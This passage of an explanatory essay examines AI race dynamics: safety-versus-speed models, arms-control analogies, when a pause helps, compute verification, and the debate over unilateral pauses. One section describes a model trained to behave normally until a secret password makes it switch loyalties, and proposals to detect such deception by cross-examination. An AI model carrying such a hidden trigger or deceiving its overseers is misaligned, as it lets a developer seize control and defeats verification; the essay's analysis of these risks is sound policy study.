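In every row, risk is lowest when the teams are ignorant of skill levels. When everyone's skill is public, the most skilled team wins, and how careful it can be depends on its margin over the second. Suppose the margin is 0.2 and enmity is full (e = 1). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team would choose something below 0.3 and win, because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader is secure only at 0.2, where the second team could not win even with no precautions. A close race is therefore very dangerous when everyone's skill is public.

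When teams know only their own skill, the weaker ones cut safety to make up for it. The danger then comes from races in which even the winner is weak. Publishing everyone's skill can be safer if enmity is low. With m and e both at 0.5, two teams face a 67% chance of disaster if all skill levels are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

Emery and colleagues traced the result about information to two extreme assumptions. One is that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. If luck also matters, a team gains less by cutting safety, and teams that learn they are far apart compete less. In their two-team version, public knowledge is then often safer than private knowledge.

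The second assumption is that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If a loser's AI can do so too, the race is more dangerous, because losers tend to be weaker teams that cut more corners on safety. Each team can also rely on the others' precautions and skimp on its own. The 2013 model also assumes that teams choose their safety level once, while a real laboratory could become more careful if it saw danger approaching.

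Not knowing rivals' progress may do harm that the 2013 model leaves out. Sarah Kreps argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that this uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely, and that a faster, more transparent race could be more stable. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, which Gan (2026) summarizes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. So whether secrecy makes a race safer depends heavily on the model. The claim that enmity makes a race more dangerous is more robust, since it still held when Emery and colleagues relaxed the assumptions.

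In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead, much as weaker teams do in the model. Participants often chose it even at the highest level of private risk. But they were playing a simplified game, and heads of state or company boards might behave differently when the stakes are real.

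### Racing toward a prize with negative value

In the 2013 model, a team always has something to gain from racing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that firms may race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In its model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, the expected value of reaching AGI becomes negative, but the firms still race. Dziuda told UChicago News that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

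*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument about timing. If a catastrophe would harm the loser as much as the winner, it cancels out when each side compares winning with losing, leaving only the fear of coming second. This is bleaker than the 2013 model, in which a team's caution at least makes its own AI safer if it wins.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms that still value the prize spend some of the money on protecting it. When there are more, extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

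Gan tried to separate the two forces in the 2011 argument, the prize for the winner and the danger that everyone shares. In his model, three racing laboratories get through takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the speed that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. The contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk, averaged over the two orders of removing the forces. The contest's share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

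These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. His result about open research depends less on the numbers. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the speed that is best for them collectively. Real laboratories publish late and keep some research private.

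## Whether rivals could agree to slow down

If a race endangers everyone in it, they might all gain from agreeing to slow down. Shulman began comparing AI control with nuclear arms control in 2009. In their 2011 abstract, Shulman and Armstrong say that states would gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to do.

The first part depends on how well the world copes with new nuclear powers. Deterrence has been stable, nuclear states protect their allies, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so one more country with the bomb is a limited threat. An AI that could start an intelligence explosion would endanger every state as soon as anyone developed it, either through an accident or by giving its developer military dominance.

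### Why control would be harder

Shulman and Armstrong expected gradual advances in AI to bring economic and humanitarian gains far larger than their near-term drawbacks. They thought it would therefore be very hard politically to restrict these advances because of a distant and unfamiliar danger, and that a complete ban would need strong evidence of very high near-term risk. They saw more promise in an agreement that let development continue under stricter safety rules and shared the benefits among all the powers.

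Verification, or checking that the parties keep an agreement, is also harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can look for the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons need, but AI research needs only skilled people and computers. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that inspectors would need "incredibly intrusive" monitoring of scientists and computers throughout each country.

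Punishing a cheater could also be difficult. Other states can impose sanctions on a country after it breaks a nuclear agreement, but a country that secretly started an intelligence explosion might be too powerful for sanctions to matter. Even three months without detection could put it years ahead.

The history of arms control gives some support to this pessimism. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, quotes Ted Greenwood's conclusion from 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped the United States from making a technological change it wanted and was able to make. Greenwood later considered the treaty on intermediate-range missiles more significant, but it too restricted one use of known technology without stopping development. But these treaties covered weapons that their owners thought they could control. A state that thought its own AI project might destroy it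 would have a selfish reason to stop, which the missile builders lacked.

### Using early AI to control later AI

Shulman and Armstrong thought early AI systems might make these problems manageable. If the first powerful systems caused no catastrophe but gave some states a decisive advantage, those states could use the systems to enforce safety rules on everyone else. The states would then have a chance to "go slow" on the next steps.

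This would solve the problem of sanctions, because nobody could resist the leader. But the leader would still have to take the first dangerous step during the race, and the other states would have to live under whatever rules it chose. Shulman and Armstrong themselves warned that a national monopoly on an intelligence explosion could become permanent, possibly as a totalitarian regime. A government that feared this outcome would have more reason to race, so the proposal could make an early agreement harder to reach.

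In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg suggested preparing institutions for a late breakthrough with a large hardware overhang. Researchers would need to recognize the risk, and there would have to be incentives to limit arms races and the spread of the technology. He also raised the possibility of slowing Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips.

Sandberg doubted that any of this would happen because, almost by definition, most people would not see the breakthrough coming and so would have little reason to maintain costly protections against it. He also asked who would want to slow down Moore's law.

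His other suggestion was to bring the takeoff forward, while hardware was still scarce. Removing the software bottleneck directly was presumably very hard, or somebody would have done it already. Brain emulation looked easier to speed up, through more work on scanning and neuroscience, and it might also produce insights that led to early AI. But if neuroscience was the bottleneck, computers would keep improving while that work went on, and the first emulations would arrive with a hardware overhang too.

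As of 2026, AI has advanced quickly and in public, so governments do not have quite the problem Sandberg feared, which was having to prepare for a breakthrough that nobody expects.

### When a pause is worth most

In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development. A later letter said only that AI posed a risk of human extinction and should be a concern alongside pandemics and nuclear weapons. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that he would support the later letter but not the one calling for a pause.

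Shulman's main reason was that a pause helps most when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous and is improving fastest. If AI is improving at 20 times the normal speed, a six-week pause holds back more than two years' worth of normal progress. He also expected governments to be much more willing to act once they had clear evidence of what AI could do.

Shulman thought that an early voluntary pause could use up the chance of a later one. If only the most worried companies stopped, the least worried would gain influence. The same would happen between countries if the United States and its allies stopped alone. The 2023 letter covered the training of large models but not the construction of chip factories and data centers, so rivals could have kept expanding their hardware. All this could make the race closer and so more dangerous.

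Shulman thought the best outcome might be an international deal to regulate the pace of progress around the time AI fully automates AI research. The second best might be a race between large international blocs in which the leader is far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety instead of two. The worst might be a very close race between companies. Tomasik had similarly written in 2013 that a race between governments could easily be better than one among a dozen private developers, who might find compromise impossible.

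The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summarized a comment Shulman had written on a post about mandatory pauses. In Wiblin's summary, people who worry about AI should look for policies that add a lot of safety without burdening skeptics much, whereas a six-month moratorium would infuriate skeptics for an uncertain gain. Shulman agreed. He ranked an early pause far below technical safety work and giving governments the ability to supervise companies. He was enthusiastic about a recent US executive order that required developers to report on the training of powerful new models, because it let the government see danger coming without slowing progress much.

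Shulman said he might think differently about a binding agreement that all the great powers supported. None of this reverses the 2011 position, which already held that a ban would need strong evidence and that a leader might be able to go slowly. The argument about when to pause is the main addition.

### Bargaining with a rival that has better AI

Shulman also discussed how a country that was behind might negotiate an agreement with the leader on safety standards for further development and a division of the proceeds. But the weaker side would struggle to judge the leader's AI. The leader would be reluctant to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because much of its bargaining power comes from having them.

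Even full access might not be enough, because a developer can train a model to behave normally until it receives a secret password and then switch loyalties. Wiblin suggested that both sides could inspect the training data and repeat the training themselves. Shulman found this too optimistic, since people have managed to hide vulnerabilities in open-source software that anyone can read. But he thought a fuller record of how a model was made would provide more chances to detect a deception.

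Shulman proposed that the weaker country use its own AI to cross-examine the stronger one's. Checking an argument is often easier than finding it, so a weaker model might detect deception by a stronger one if both had to follow strict rules. For example, the stronger side might have to preregister and film its experiments, and its answers would have to be consistent. He thought this might narrow the gap on some critical questions.

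This is a more definite proposal for verification than anything in the 2011 abstract, but it requires testing whether a model much better than its questioner can still mislead the questioner, and nobody can run that test safely at the last minute. Shulman encouraged governments to fund research on hidden loyalties in any case, because a government that relies on a contractor's AI needs to know that the contractor cannot take control of the AI with a code word.

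### Monitoring and cheating in 2026

Large data centers have made verification easier than Shulman and Armstrong supposed. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that leading AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain. Inspectors could therefore track chips and watch large sites before trying to follow individual researchers. Outsiders can already learn something about such sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data center.

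Better algorithms make cheating easier. The executive order that Shulman welcomed required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need fewer than 4 × 10^24 in three years. A treaty would have to keep lowering its limit, and each reduction would bring more ordinary computers under inspection.

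Inspections can also reveal secrets. An article in War on the Rocks, a defense and foreign policy publication, discusses what else inspectors learn while checking for a violation, and whether they would find one soon enough to be useful. Secrecy is a problem even when a company cooperates, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's study show. The United States and China would be far less willing to let each other's inspectors into their laboratories than Anthropic was to cooperate with METR.

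Some outside checking has begun in the United States. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The commitment is voluntary and does not cover Chinese developers.

Carlsmith mentions an unusual answer to the problem of late sanctions, in which countries cooperate to build their data centers in places or ways that leave them open to attack if the agreement breaks down. The others could then stop a violator before it became too strong. This would work only if they noticed the violation in time and the violator had no hidden data centers, which become easier to build as algorithms improve.

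### The dispute over stopping alone

Anthropic tried a limited slowdown without waiting for a treaty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Google was roughly six weeks behind Anthropic in October, so a company can give up much of its lead without delaying dangerous capabilities by much.

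A few weeks earlier, the blogger Scott Alexander had criticized a position he called SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". It holds that worried companies and countries should stop even if they expect their rivals to continue, and that worried employees should resign. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander wants a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. He therefore places much of his remaining hope in companies that take alignment seriously, and SURA would take them out of the race.

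Alexander's fallback, "Plan C", is for these companies to build a lead, pause among themselves when AI becomes truly dangerous, and work on safety until the others have almost caught up. This resembles Shulman's second-best outcome, except that the leaders are companies rather than international blocs. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, agrees with Alexander that leaders need a margin to take precautions that slow them down. Decker argues that if they paused now, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

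The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander argued against too weak a version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026) defends a version in which a company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps all capabilities research, and moves the staff to alignment and products. The company invites others to join and resumes training if they don't. This limits the disadvantage that worried Shulman, though the company still falls somewhat behind while it waits. Irving also disputes that a promise to pause if others do is simply easier to ask of a company. To keep such a promise, the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do.

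Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) argues that it amounts to racing ahead because "we are the good guys". He prefers rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them, and any company or country could apply Plan C's reasoning to itself. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes Alexander's reply that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most alignment-minded companies. Alexander accepts that those companies might fail to agree.

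Both sides want a mutual pause and disagree mainly about how to prepare for its failure. Irving's proposal has the advantage that a company could try it and learn whether rivals respond. The case for Plan C depends on companies pausing just when, by Shulman's own account of takeoff, a few more weeks of work would be most valuable to them.

### Is slowing down really against each side's interest?

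Carlsmith argues that an AI race may be a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does.

In Carlsmith's example, a country that builds superintelligence while its rival waits faces a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of leading the world. If the rival builds it first, there is a 60% chance of extinction and a 40% chance that the rival leads the world. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10%, and the surviving world is somewhere between what the two countries want.

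To work out when a country benefits from waiting, we can give extinction a value of 0, a world led by that country a value of 1, and a world led by its rival a value of v. We assume the compromise world is worth the average, (1 + v)/2.

- If the rival waits, rushing is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2. Waiting is better if v is above 1/9.
- If the rival rushes, waiting is worth only 0.4v. Rushing is better, because it gives the country some chance of the outcome worth 0.5.

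So even a country that values its rival's victory at only a fifth of its own should wait if it can trust the rival to wait. In the 2013 race model's terms, this holds for any enmity below 8/9. Verification would then be easier than in a prisoner's dilemma, because its main purpose would be to reassure countries that already preferred to keep the agreement. But the result depends on both sides believing in the danger. Carlsmith notes that a government that thinks the risk is imaginary will rush whatever its rival does, and may not want an agreement at all.

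Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, suspects that people exaggerate how hard it would be to agree to slow down. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei have all warned of a huge danger, and they have the money and connections to negotiate with one another and to approach China's leader. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) argues that slowing down too much is a comparatively minor worry, because a society that stopped AI development would be unlikely to forget about something so valuable. But the executives also depend on investors who expect rapid progress, and an agreement among them would not bind the companies that stayed out or the Chinese government.
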